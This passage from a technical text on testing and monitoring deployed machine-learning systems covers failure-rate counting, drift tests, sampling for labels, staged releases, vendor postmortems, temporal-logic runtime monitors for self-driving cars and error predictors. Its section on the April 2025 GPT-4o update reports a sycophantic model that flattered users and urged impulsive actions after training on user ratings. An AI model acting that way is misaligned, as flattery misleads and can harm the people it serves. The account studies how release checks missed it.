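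Someone also has to notice every failure. If the clerks overlook half of the wrong refunds, 30,000 runs with no reported failures support an upper bound of only 1 in 5,000 on the failure rate.

The runs must follow the operational profile, and the profile must not change. If foreign orders grew from 2% to 20% of cases, the agent in the earlier example would fail once in 2,400 cases, seven times as often as before, even though the agent itself was the same. The old test is little help here because only about 600 of its 30,000 runs concerned foreign orders, and 600 runs without a failure support an upper bound of only 1 in 200 on the failure rate for that group.

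Finally, the system must stay the same during the count. A new model version may introduce regressions, so strictly the count restarts with each update. Engineers may reasonably give the old results some weight after a small change, but they need to argue that the change cannot have affected anything else, which is hard for a retrained network. Frequent updates therefore make it almost impossible to demonstrate very low failure rates by counting. The shop would need seven months of checks, and its supplier may replace the model before then.

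### Detecting drift

A change in the profile undermines earlier results, so engineers compare recent inputs with older ones. They often use the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which works on any single number they can compute for each input, such as the price of the item a customer wants to return.

The engineer takes n prices from the test period and m from last week. For every price v, F₁(v) is the share of old prices at or below v, and F₂(v) is the same share for the new ones. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two, max |F₁(v) − F₂(v)|. If both samples came from the same distribution, D would exceed

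1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm))

only about 5% of the time. With 1,000 prices in each sample this threshold is 0.061. If 40% of the old items cost at most $30 and 52% of the new ones do, then D is at least 0.12, and the test reports drift.

With 100,000 prices in each sample, the threshold falls to 0.006, and a shift of one percentage point sets off the alarm. The test can therefore flag a real difference that is too small to matter. An engineer who tests 50 such numbers should also expect two or three false alarms a week, even if nothing has changed.

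Large, genuine drift doesn't necessarily mean more errors either. Suppose the cheap items come from a faulty batch of kettles, and every customer has the same simple, legitimate claim. The profile has moved towards cases the agent handles well, so its failure rate falls. In the formula Σ pₖfₖ, a change in the shares pₖ raises the overall failure rate only if it favours the kinds of demand with high failure rates fₖ. Errors can also increase without any drift in the messages, as in the earlier example where a shorter return period changed the correct answers. Drift alarms are therefore a poor substitute for labelling recent cases, though an alarm is a good reason to label some.

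### Choosing which inputs to label

Checking a refund conversation takes a person's time, and a harder task may need an expert. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) proposed reducing the number of labels needed by selecting a sample that, as a whole, resembles the operational data in the tested network's internal representation. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) argues that a representative sample can be wasteful when the model is already accurate, because people then spend most of their time confirming correct answers.

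Later methods send more of the labels to doubtful inputs and correct for the imbalance afterwards. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, do it in four steps:

1. A smaller, cheaper model answers every input ten times. A program groups the ten answers by meaning and computes their semantic entropy, −Σ q log q, where q is the share of answers in each group. The entropy is zero if all ten agree and grows as they scatter.
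2. The inputs with zero entropy form one group, or stratum. The rest go into four equally large strata, from low entropy to high.
3. Each stratum receives labels in proportion to N × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75), where N is the number of inputs in it and p is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one.
4. People label a random sample from each stratum. The overall error rate is the average of the strata's error rates, weighted by their sizes.

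The third step follows the statistician Jerzy Neyman's result that labels are most useful where outcomes vary most. If every answer in a stratum is right, fifty labels there are no more informative than one. The true variation is unknown before labelling, so the step uses disagreement among the smaller model's own answers as a proxy.

Suppose the shop has 10,000 recent cases, money for 200 labels and, for simplicity, only two strata. In 7,000 cases the small model's answers always agree with each other, so p = 1 and the weight is 7,000 × 0.75 = 5,250. In the other 3,000, p is 0.5 and the weight is 3,000 × 1.25 = 3,750. The first stratum therefore gets 117 labels and the second 83, compared with 140 and 60 under a proportional split. If the clerks find one error among the 117 and ten among the 83, the estimated error rate is 0.7 × 1/117 + 0.3 × 10/83, or 4.2%. Dividing 11 errors by 200 labels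 would give 5.5%, which is too high because the clerks labelled a larger share of the cases where errors were likely.

On four benchmarks, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform random sampling to reach the same precision, with an average reduction of 22.9%. On one of them, it needed 144 labels instead of 200. The benchmarks had answers that a program could parse and compare, and the researchers left open-ended tasks for later. A refund conversation is closer to an open-ended task, so the reduction on live traffic could well be different.

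Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used automatic judges, mostly language models, to score responses, then sorted the responses into ten bins by score. Sampling proportionally within the bins and taking a weighted average of the human labels gave most of the benefit. Correcting the result with the scores could reduce the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

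Giving more labels to the bins where the judge's scores were uncertain changed the error by anything from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase across 19 question-answering systems. In the worst case, the scores showed almost no uncertainty in the top bin, so the rule cut its labels from 25 to five, although people rejected 23% of the answers in it. The method of Liu, Liu and colleagues partly protects against this, because its constant of 0.75 limits any stratum to about 1.7 times as many labels per input as another. A team that has never tried these methods should probably start with proportional sampling.

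Engineers often want to find failures as well as count them, because they can use the failures they find in the next repair. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compared eight sampling methods on 11 networks with 200 labels each. Six of the eight, including simple random sampling, estimated accuracy about equally well. The methods differed much more in how many failures they found. On networks that read handwritten digits, random sampling found about 15 failures per 200 labels. A method that picked inputs in proportion to the network's lack of confidence found about 70, and its estimates were still sound. The method that found the most, about 80, gave worse estimates.

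Even with these methods, showing that a failure rate is very low takes many labels. By the rule of three, if 200 randomly sampled outputs are labeled and none is wrong, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1.5%.

### Trying a new version on live traffic

An update is the moment when old evidence counts for least, so engineers often expose a new version to real use by degrees.

In shadow running, the new version receives copies of live inputs, but users see only the old version's outputs. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes a close equivalent in robotics, where engineers test a separate instance of the system in the production environment. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, distinguishes tests in production from replaying field data in the developers' own environment. Shadow running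 is safe as long as the engineers disconnect the tool that pays refunds. But it shares the main weakness of an offline test, because the customer's next message always responds to the old agent. Comparing the two versions' outputs takes little effort, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that both make.

A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users or servers, and engineers widen the share if nothing goes wrong. The new version's outputs affect what happens next, so its failures are real, but they reach few people. The sample is also small. If a shop has 100,000 conversations a day and sends 1% of them to the canary, a first day without failures supports an upper bound of only 0.3% on the failure rate. A canary can also miss harm that takes weeks to develop, or a fault that depends on something absent from the canary group, such as another type of hardware.

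An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares a metric, such as the share of conversations that end in a complaint. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but detecting small differences takes a lot of traffic. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in complaints from 1% to 1.1%, at the usual 5% significance level, the shop needs about 163,000 conversations in each group. The test also misses failures that the metric doesn't capture. If an agent approved every request, including those it should refuse, few users would complain.

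If the new version performs badly, engineers can restore the old one. This rollback is quick when they know which change to reverse, and they don't need to understand the fault first. But it doesn't recover refunds the agent has already paid, and the old version may be out of date. If the update taught the agent that the return period is now 14 days, rolling back restores the 30-day rule. Service can also fail again after a rollback. In a 2026 outage of ChatGPT and related products, OpenAI restored service by rolling back a faulty configuration, but a separate, undetected bug in its deployment system then contributed to a second disruption.

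### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before launch. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and in small A/B tests users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

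OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, combined badly. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B tests also included these ratings among their metrics, so the company was partly testing the model on the same signal it had used in training, and a good result was weaker evidence than it looked.

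Early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours and ended about five days after the first release.

OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and planned an optional early-access phase for some updates.

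### Anthropic's two postmortems

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes faults in the systems that serve the company's Claude models to users. On 5 August, a routing error began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others.

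Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other was in a compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code for one type of chip. It sometimes caused a shortcut for finding the most probable next piece of text to return completely wrong results. Engineers exposed this bug when they removed a December 2024 workaround that had been hiding it, because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

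Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and deploys to small canary groups first. The evaluations did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Mixing misrouted requests with correctly routed ones would have made detection even harder. If a model's error rate is normally 5% but 15% on misrouted requests, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall rate to 5.08%. By the same calculation as for the A/B test, detecting that rise would take nearly 1.2 million requests in each group.

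Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from ordinary complaints. It opened an investigation in late August as the reports became more frequent and persistent. Privacy controls slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, although the postmortem reported that the routing fix was still being rolled out to customers on Amazon's cloud service.

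Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation. The incident is a problem for anyone counting failure-free runs, because the system behind an agent can change without a new model version. A shop whose refund agent used Sonnet 4 would have had no version change to prompt a retest.

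Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated seven months later on 23 April 2026, again traces complaints to three separate changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. In its tests, this had made the agent slightly less intelligent and much faster, but users turned out to prefer more intelligence and longer waits. On 26 March the company tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent worse at coding.

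The second of these changes had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug only affected sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. The instruction about short answers had shown no regression in weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

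Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic responded with broader evaluations for every change to the system prompt. For changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, it promised gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more users. It also wants more of its staff to use the same build as the public.

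| Change | Went live | Fix or rollback | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | Rollback began 28 April, took about a day | 5 days |
| Claude: routing error | 5 August 2025 | First fix 4 September | 30 days |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude: compiler bug | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | About 10 and 18 days |
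| Claude Code: less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code: short answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

These are the companies' own accounts of cases in which their checks failed. They leave out the faulty releases that the same checks stopped, so they can't be used to estimate how often canaries or A/B tests work. They show that user reports played a large part in finding the faults, but such reports are biased towards answers that people dislike and can recognise as bad. Plenty of people liked the sycophantic model at first, and a customer who receives too large a refund has no reason to report it. The shop still has to pay someone to check a sample for failures like these.

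## Monitors that check written requirements

Clerks who check a sample of refunds find failures days or weeks late. Runtime verification checks every run as it happens, but only against requirements written in a form a program can evaluate.

One driving requirement is that once a new stop sign controls the car's lane, the car must stop before passing it. Toledo (2025) built a monitor for this rule in *SD4AS*, a dissertation on safe autonomous driving. At each time step, the instrumentation determines whether two statements are true: a stop sign controls the car's lane (hasStop), and the car's speed is practically zero (isStopped). The set of statements true at one step is an event, and the sequence of events is a trace. A formal property is a precise condition that divides traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

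The monitor is a finite automaton, which consists of a few states and a table that gives the next state for each event. This one has four states, and it cannot leave the state that means "violated". In a simulated drive by TCP, a research driving system, it went through these steps:

| Time | hasStop | isStopped | State of the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 s | False | False | No sign applies |
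| 21 s | True | False | A sign applies, and the car has yet to stop |
| 22 s | True | False | Unchanged |
| 23 s | False | False | Violated |

The monitor's verdict applies only to this drive and proves nothing about roads the car has not yet driven on. Testing also examines single runs, but engineers choose them in advance. Model checking determines whether a property holds on every possible execution of a mathematical model of the system. Bollig (2026) points out in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, that the answer can mislead if the model is only approximate, because the model may include executions that could never happen. A model of a steering network would also have to cover its possible inputs, and even a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible values. A runtime monitor needs no model of the network.

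### Temporal operators

Engineers usually write such properties in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→).

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p is true at the next step |
| F p ("eventually") | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p ("always") | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q ("until") | q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that |

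The stop-sign rule then becomes:

G((¬hasStop ∧ X hasStop) → X(hasStop U (isStopped ∨ G hasStop)))

Whenever no sign applies at one step and one applies at the next, the sign must then keep applying until the car has stopped. Without the last part, G hasStop, a drive that ends while the car is still approaching the sign would count as a violation.

A program can translate a formula like this into an automaton. The automaton can be very large. For the standard method, *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives a double exponential bound on its size, growing like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. But many useful rules need only a few states, and once the automaton is built, each new event takes a single look-up.

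### Satisfied, violated or undecided

A monitor has to judge a run before the run ends, so it usually gives one of three verdicts. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines them by how the run could continue. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation satisfies the property and "violated" if every continuation violates it, so neither of these verdicts can change later. Otherwise, the verdict is "undecided".

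| Property | Formula | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave the lane | G inLane | Yes, with one departure | No, the car may leave later |
| Eventually reach the destination | F arrived | No, the car may arrive later | Yes, by arriving |
| Return to the lane centre infinitely often | G F centred | No | No |

A monitor can never reach a verdict on the last property, because whatever it has observed so far could be followed by endless returns to the centre or by none. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar example, in which a drone must reach and leave its destination infinitely often.

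Bollig calls a property monitorable if, whatever the monitor has observed so far, some finite continuation would lead to a definite verdict. "Never leave the lane" is a safety property, meaning that a finite run can show any violation. "Eventually reach the destination" is a co-safety property, meaning that a finite run can show that it is satisfied. Both kinds are monitorable, and so are some properties of neither kind, such as "eventually reach the destination, or never leave the lane". A car that leaves its lane can still satisfy this property by arriving, so a definite verdict always remains possible, though it may never come. An early definition of monitorability was stricter. According to *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023), it amounted to safety properties whose violations a program can enumerate.

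Engineers can often avoid the problem by adding a deadline, though someone then has to justify its length. For example, if the car must return to the lane centre at least once every ten seconds, then ten seconds without a return is a violation.

Monitorability also depends on what the monitor can observe. Bollig describes a system whose faulty and correct runs produce identical observations, so no monitor can tell them apart. In another of Bollig's examples, a visible sign always follows the fault, but the delay has no upper limit. The monitor will eventually detect the fault, but this may be too late for a car that will cross the line in two seconds.

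### Measuring the margin

A verdict of "violated" comes too late to prevent the violation, and "undecided" doesn't show how close the car is to one. Signal temporal logic deals with this by working on measured quantities, such as distance and speed, and allowing time limits on its operators. Its quantitative reading, called robustness, measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a property. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, trace the logic to a 2004 paper by Maler and Nickovic.

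One requirement might be that the car's distance d from the lane centre always stays below 1.0 metre, written G(d < 1.0), where G means "always". The margin of a single reading is 1.0 − d. Because "always" requires every reading to meet the limit, its margin is the lowest so far. "Eventually" takes the highest margin, "and" takes the lower of two margins, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

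| Reading | Distance from centre | Margin of the reading | Margin of the requirement so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 m | 0.7 m | 0.7 m | Undecided |
| 2 | 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 0.4 m | Undecided |
| 3 | 0.9 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | Undecided |
| 4 | 1.1 m | −0.1 m | −0.1 m | Violated |

The margin shrinks from the first reading onward, but the verdict changes only at the fourth, so an engineer can use the margin to set an earlier alarm. In *Scene Flow Specifications*, Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2025) suggest replacing "do not cross into the opposing lane" with "do not come within 25 centimetres of it". The same buffer here would raise the alarm at the third reading, when the margin falls from 0.4 to 0.1 metres.

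The margin is an imperfect measure of danger. It reflects only the worst moment, so a car that is 1.1 metres off centre for a tenth of a second gets the same score as one that stays there for a minute. It also mixes units, which can hide the more pressing problem. For example, if the requirement also limits speed to below 25 metres per second, a car at 24.95 has a speed margin of 0.05, which is lower than a distance margin of 0.1 metres, even though the distance is more pressing. Engineers usually need to rescale the quantities before combining them.

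### Getting from pixels to statements

The calculation above assumes that the distance of 0.9 metres is correct. A simulator provides the exact distance, but on a road a trained lane detector may have to estimate it from a camera image. If the detector mistakes a strip of tar for the lane marking, the monitor can compute a comfortable margin for a car that is already over the line. When the steering and the monitor use the same detector, its errors affect both at the same time.

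Only systems with trained components have this difficulty. Their requirements are about lanes, pedestrians and stop signs, but the available data are pixels or another network's estimates. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues conclude that engineers generally cannot characterise violations in deep learning systems precisely, so they have to monitor surrogates. Error predictors rely on such surrogates and need no written requirement. The alternative is to keep the requirement and find better data on the things it mentions.

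One such source is a sensor that the trained component doesn't use. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is in front of the car, so the monitor can check a rule such as "no object within 10 metres at speeds above 15 metres per second" without recognising the object. A detailed map with satellite positioning gives a second estimate of the lane position. If two sources are each badly wrong once in 1,000 readings, and their errors are independent, both are wrong together once in a million. But heavy snow can spoil both at once, so the true rate may be far higher.

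Engineers can also check a network's outputs against each other. If a detector finds a pedestrian in one image, misses them in the next and finds them again in the one after, and the images are a twentieth of a second apart, the pedestrian was there all along. A rule that flags such a gap is called a model assertion, a condition that a model's outputs should meet whatever the right answer is. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) lets engineers write conditions of this type in a temporal logic for objects in video, and monitors the output of object detectors and trackers as it arrives. For example, a condition can require that any object reported with 80% confidence is reported again in the next image with at least 60%. Such rules need no labels, but they only detect inconsistency, so they don't catch a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every image. They also raise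 a false alarm when a pedestrian steps behind a van, unless they allow for hidden objects.

A third approach is to have the monitor account for uncertainty in its inputs. If the lane estimate of 0.9 metres could be off by 0.2 either way, the margin lies between −0.1 and 0.3 metres, so the monitor should not report that the car is within its limit. At 1.1 metres the margin lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so a violation isn't certain either. A cautious designer would have the monitor raise an alarm in both cases.

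Kapoor and colleagues set such a threshold from data. They use a pretrained network, called an encoder, that turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar scenes getting similar lists. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, such as the car being at its goal. The statement "the car is at the goal" then counts as true if the current image's list is within a distance ε of a reference list. The researchers choose ε in three steps:

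1. They collect n calibration runs in which they know when the car really was at the goal.
2. For each run, they take the largest distance between the reference and any image that really shows the goal.
3. They sort these n distances and pick the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and α is the error rate they will accept.

With 99 runs and α = 0.1, ε is the 90th smallest distance. In a new run under the same conditions, the monitor has at least a 90% chance of recognising the goal in all the images that show it.

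In a simple simulated driving task, the monitor recognised 93% of goal images with this threshold, compared with 83% with a threshold that balanced both kinds of error. The share of its detections that were correct fell from 87% to 79%, which is reasonable when a miss is more dangerous than a false alarm. On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor used the balanced threshold and ordered the phases of a task correctly in four of five episodes. It failed in the fifth, where different phases looked alike. The 90% guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, so drift weakens it when the monitor is most needed.

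### Scene graphs and nine driving rules

Some rules depend on how objects relate to each other. A scene graph represents the objects as nodes and their relations as labelled links. In *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs*, Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2023) proposed using these graphs to connect sensor data with driving rules.

For the stop-sign rule, the graph might contain an "is in" link from the car to lane 2 and a "controls traffic of" link from a stop line to lane 2. A query collects the lanes the car is in and the lanes that a stop line controls. If the two sets overlap, hasStop is true. The monitor adds the car's speed to the graph to determine isStopped, then passes both values to the automaton.

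Toledo tested the method in the CARLA simulator on InterFuser, TCP and LAV, three of the top research systems from a public driving competition. The nine rules came from Virginia's driving code. Three of them contained an adjustable number, such as a time limit, and Toledo tried three values for each, which made 15 monitors. Each system drove ten routes, and each monitor counted at most one violation per route.

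| Rule | InterFuser | TCP | LAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the opposing lane | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Stop at stop signs | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Do not stop without a reason | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Clear a junction within 5 seconds | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Clear a junction within 10 seconds | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead (all three values) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 15 monitors (out of 150) | 72 | 51 | 65 |

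The monitors found 188 violations out of a possible 450. They ran twice a second, because building the graph and checking the rules took 0.36 seconds on average. That is fast enough to monitor a lane change, which takes several seconds, but at 50 km/h the car covers about seven metres between checks.

The experiment shows that the monitors can find violations when the scene graph is correct. The graphs came from the simulator's record of where everything was, so the experiment does not show that the monitors would find violations on a road. Toledo warns that in a real car any perception error would carry over into the monitors' verdict.

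The dissertation therefore also tests how well models that process images and text can build graphs from real photographs. It measures this with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported relations that are correct with the share of true relations that the model reports, and is 1 for a perfect result. The best model, which Toledo had trained further for this task, scored 0.74 from the image alone. It scored 0.93 when it also received the true outline box of each object, but a real car would need another detector to supply the boxes. It took about five seconds per image, ten times the limit for two checks a second. The underlying model dates from 2023, so newer ones may well be faster and more accurate. The graphs also left out lanes, traffic lights and signs, so they could not support the stop-sign rule.

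In *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025), engineers instead draw the required situation as a graph, and a program compares it with the observed one. The comparison method is not yet suitable for runtime use.

### Where the requirements come from

The Virginia code forbids following another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable and prudent". The law does not give a number, so whoever writes the specification must choose one that a program can check. Much of the work of specification consists of such choices, and the monitor will apply them even when they are bad.

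Toledo's rule against stopping without a reason counted a vehicle ahead as a reason only if it was within seven metres. Of the 17 violations reported, nine were unjustified stops. In four others the car had stopped behind a vehicle slightly further away, and in the remaining four a traffic light was just changing from red. The monitor applied the rule correctly in all 17 cases, but the rule itself was at fault in the last eight. Changing a threshold can also make violations disappear. TCP broke the junction rule on eight routes with a five-second limit and on none with a ten-second limit, although its driving was exactly the same.

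Sometimes the language can't express the rule. An engineer might define "following too closely" as being too close to a vehicle at two steps in a row. A car that is briefly close to a van, changes lanes and is then briefly close to another car would break this rule without having followed anyone. The formula can't require the vehicle to be the same both times. Woodlief and colleagues added variables that keep referring to the same object over time. Their language can express 110 of the 114 sections of the Virginia code that apply to autonomous vehicles, compared with 87 for the earlier language.

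The new rules detected 34 failures to yield at junctions in 30 simulated drives by the same three systems. The more precise rules take more computing time, which grows with the number of objects in the scene, so the monitor is most likely to miss its half-second limit at crowded junctions. With all the rules running in parallel, it processed 99.6% of images within that limit, but the slowest took over 13 seconds.

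Writing these formulas by hand takes someone who knows both the traffic law and the logic, so researchers have tried having language models draft them. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that this could make runtime verification easier to adopt, but that nobody should accept the drafts without checking them. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines small language models with retrieved examples and a grammar that blocks malformed formulas. For one model with 7 billion parameters, this raised the share of well-formed formulas from 10% to 93%, but the share with the right meaning rose from 7% to at most 40%. With a 12-billion-parameter model, 93% of formulas were well-formed and 67% had the right meaning. Larger models may do better, but the gap between the two shares matters more than how high they are, because a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning produces a monitor that runs but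 checks the wrong requirement, whereas a malformed formula stops the tool at once.

Checking a formula's meaning is hard to automate. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses a second language model to judge whether a draft matches a reference formula, partly because two correct formulas may use different names for the same thing. This judge can also make mistakes. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), six models translated 15 requirements five times each, and the researchers checked all 450 formulas by hand. The models also explained their formulas in ordinary language so that a developer could spot a wrong assumption.

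That study also measured how often pairs of the five translations of a requirement agreed. If four translations are equivalent and one differs, six of the ten pairs agree. Low agreement suggests that the requirement is ambiguous, but high agreement is weaker evidence because a model can misread a sentence the same way five times.

Published results may also leave out the requirements that engineers most need. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) translates industrial requirements but excludes those with explicit time limits, such as a response within five seconds, because linear temporal logic cannot express them directly. Braking and steering requirements often have such limits.

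Engineers can test the formula like other software, no matter who writes it. They can run it on recorded drives that people have already judged, including some that fall just inside or just outside the limit, and examine each case where the formula's result differs from the human judgment. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues note that a monitor is easier to test than the network it monitors, because its task is narrower and its output is a yes or no.

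Such tests can also expose conflicts between rules. In one of Woodlief and colleagues' scenarios, a car reached a junction first and correctly let an ambulance go ahead. The monitor, which also checked other road users, reported the ambulance for not waiting its turn because the section on taking turns makes no exception for emergency vehicles. An engineer who sees the alarm can add one. A requirement that nobody thought of is harder to find because it raises no alarm. For example, a car with perfect monitors for lanes, stop signs and following distance could still drive into a flooded underpass without raising an alarm.

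## Monitors that predict when a model is wrong

An error predictor might raise an alarm in the flooded underpass even without a written rule about water, because it relies on indirect signs of error, such as an image unlike any in the training data. But the alarm means only that a score has passed a threshold, so engineers have to find out how often such alarms are right.

The easiest number for a monitor to use is the model's own confidence. A classifier usually ends with a softmax, a function that turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and its confidence is the highest of these. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, examined this number for VGG-16, an image classifier, on small photographs from ten classes. Confidence was above 80% for 63% of its wrong predictions, so an alarm that went off below 80% would have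 missed them. A steering network such as DAVE-2 provides no such confidence score, because it outputs an angle without a probability.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong

Researchers have proposed many better scores, but these measure different things. An input is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, if it is unlike the training data. A model is uncertain if repeated runs, or equally good versions of it, give different outputs. An output is wrong if it differs from the right answer. Each can occur without the other two, as three imaginary customers of the refund agent show.

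| Customer's request | Unfamiliar input? | Uncertain model? | Wrong output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks in rhyming verse to return a faulty kettle that arrived yesterday | Yes | No, every run approves | No |
| Writes, as many customers do, that the parcel came "about two weeks ago", when the limit is 14 days and it came 13 days ago | No | Yes, six runs in ten approve | No, the agent approves |
| Asks for a refund after 20 days, just after the shop cut the limit from 30 days to 14 | No | No, every run approves | Yes |

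Neither a monitor for unfamiliar inputs nor one for uncertainty would raise an alarm about the third customer.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor should aim to reject the inputs its model gets wrong, familiar or not, rather than to detect unfamiliar inputs. In their experiments, very good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and did not show which monitor was best at catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, adopts the same goal and notes that even the training set often contains inputs the classifier gets wrong.

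Unfamiliarity can still be worth monitoring alongside other things. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combine three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

1. The first compares the aircraft's position and angle with the approach for which engineers designed the system.
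2. The second measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and number of edges, and rejects values that were rare in training. If each check rejects the most extreme 1% of ordinary images, and the four are independent, together they reject about 4%.
3. The third examines the network's internal values after it has processed the image, and compares them with those from correct detections.

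Only 64% of the 12,212 training images in Dario and colleagues' dataset lay within the intended approach. An image can therefore resemble a network's training data and still fall outside the network's intended use. Dario and colleagues also point out that many tools labeled "out-of-distribution detectors" use the model's internal values or outputs. Such a tool may raise an alarm because of an odd input or because of how the model handles an ordinary one, so they recommend judging these tools by the model errors they catch.

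### Reconstruction error: SelfOracle

SelfOracle, a tool that Stocco and Calzana built with two colleagues, measures unfamiliarity. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from that list. An autoencoder that has only learned from sunny drives rebuilds sunny roads well and snowy ones badly. The score is the mean squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x′:

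d(x, x′) = (1/WHC) Σ (x − x′)²

The sum runs over every pixel and colour channel, and W, H and C are the image's width, height and number of channels. The researchers set the threshold as follows:

1. They compute the score of every image from normal drives.
2. They fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to these scores.
3. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and set the threshold θ so that a share ε of the fitted curve lies above it.
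4. During a drive, the tool averages the last few scores and raises an alarm if the average exceeds θ. The averaging keeps a single odd image from setting it off.

In one example, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives a mean score of 15/392, or 0.038. Accepting 5% false alarms puts the threshold at 0.056, and accepting 1% puts it at 0.065. An average score of 0.060 would raise an alarm at the 5% setting but not at the 1% setting.

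Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle in 72 simulations, with three steering networks on three tracks. In 63 of them they added rain, snow, fog, changing daylight or a combination. They counted a crash or a departure from the road as predicted if the alarm came in a three-second window that ended at least four seconds before the failure. The best type of autoencoder predicted 405 of 526 failures (77%) with ε at 5%, and 56% with ε at 1%.

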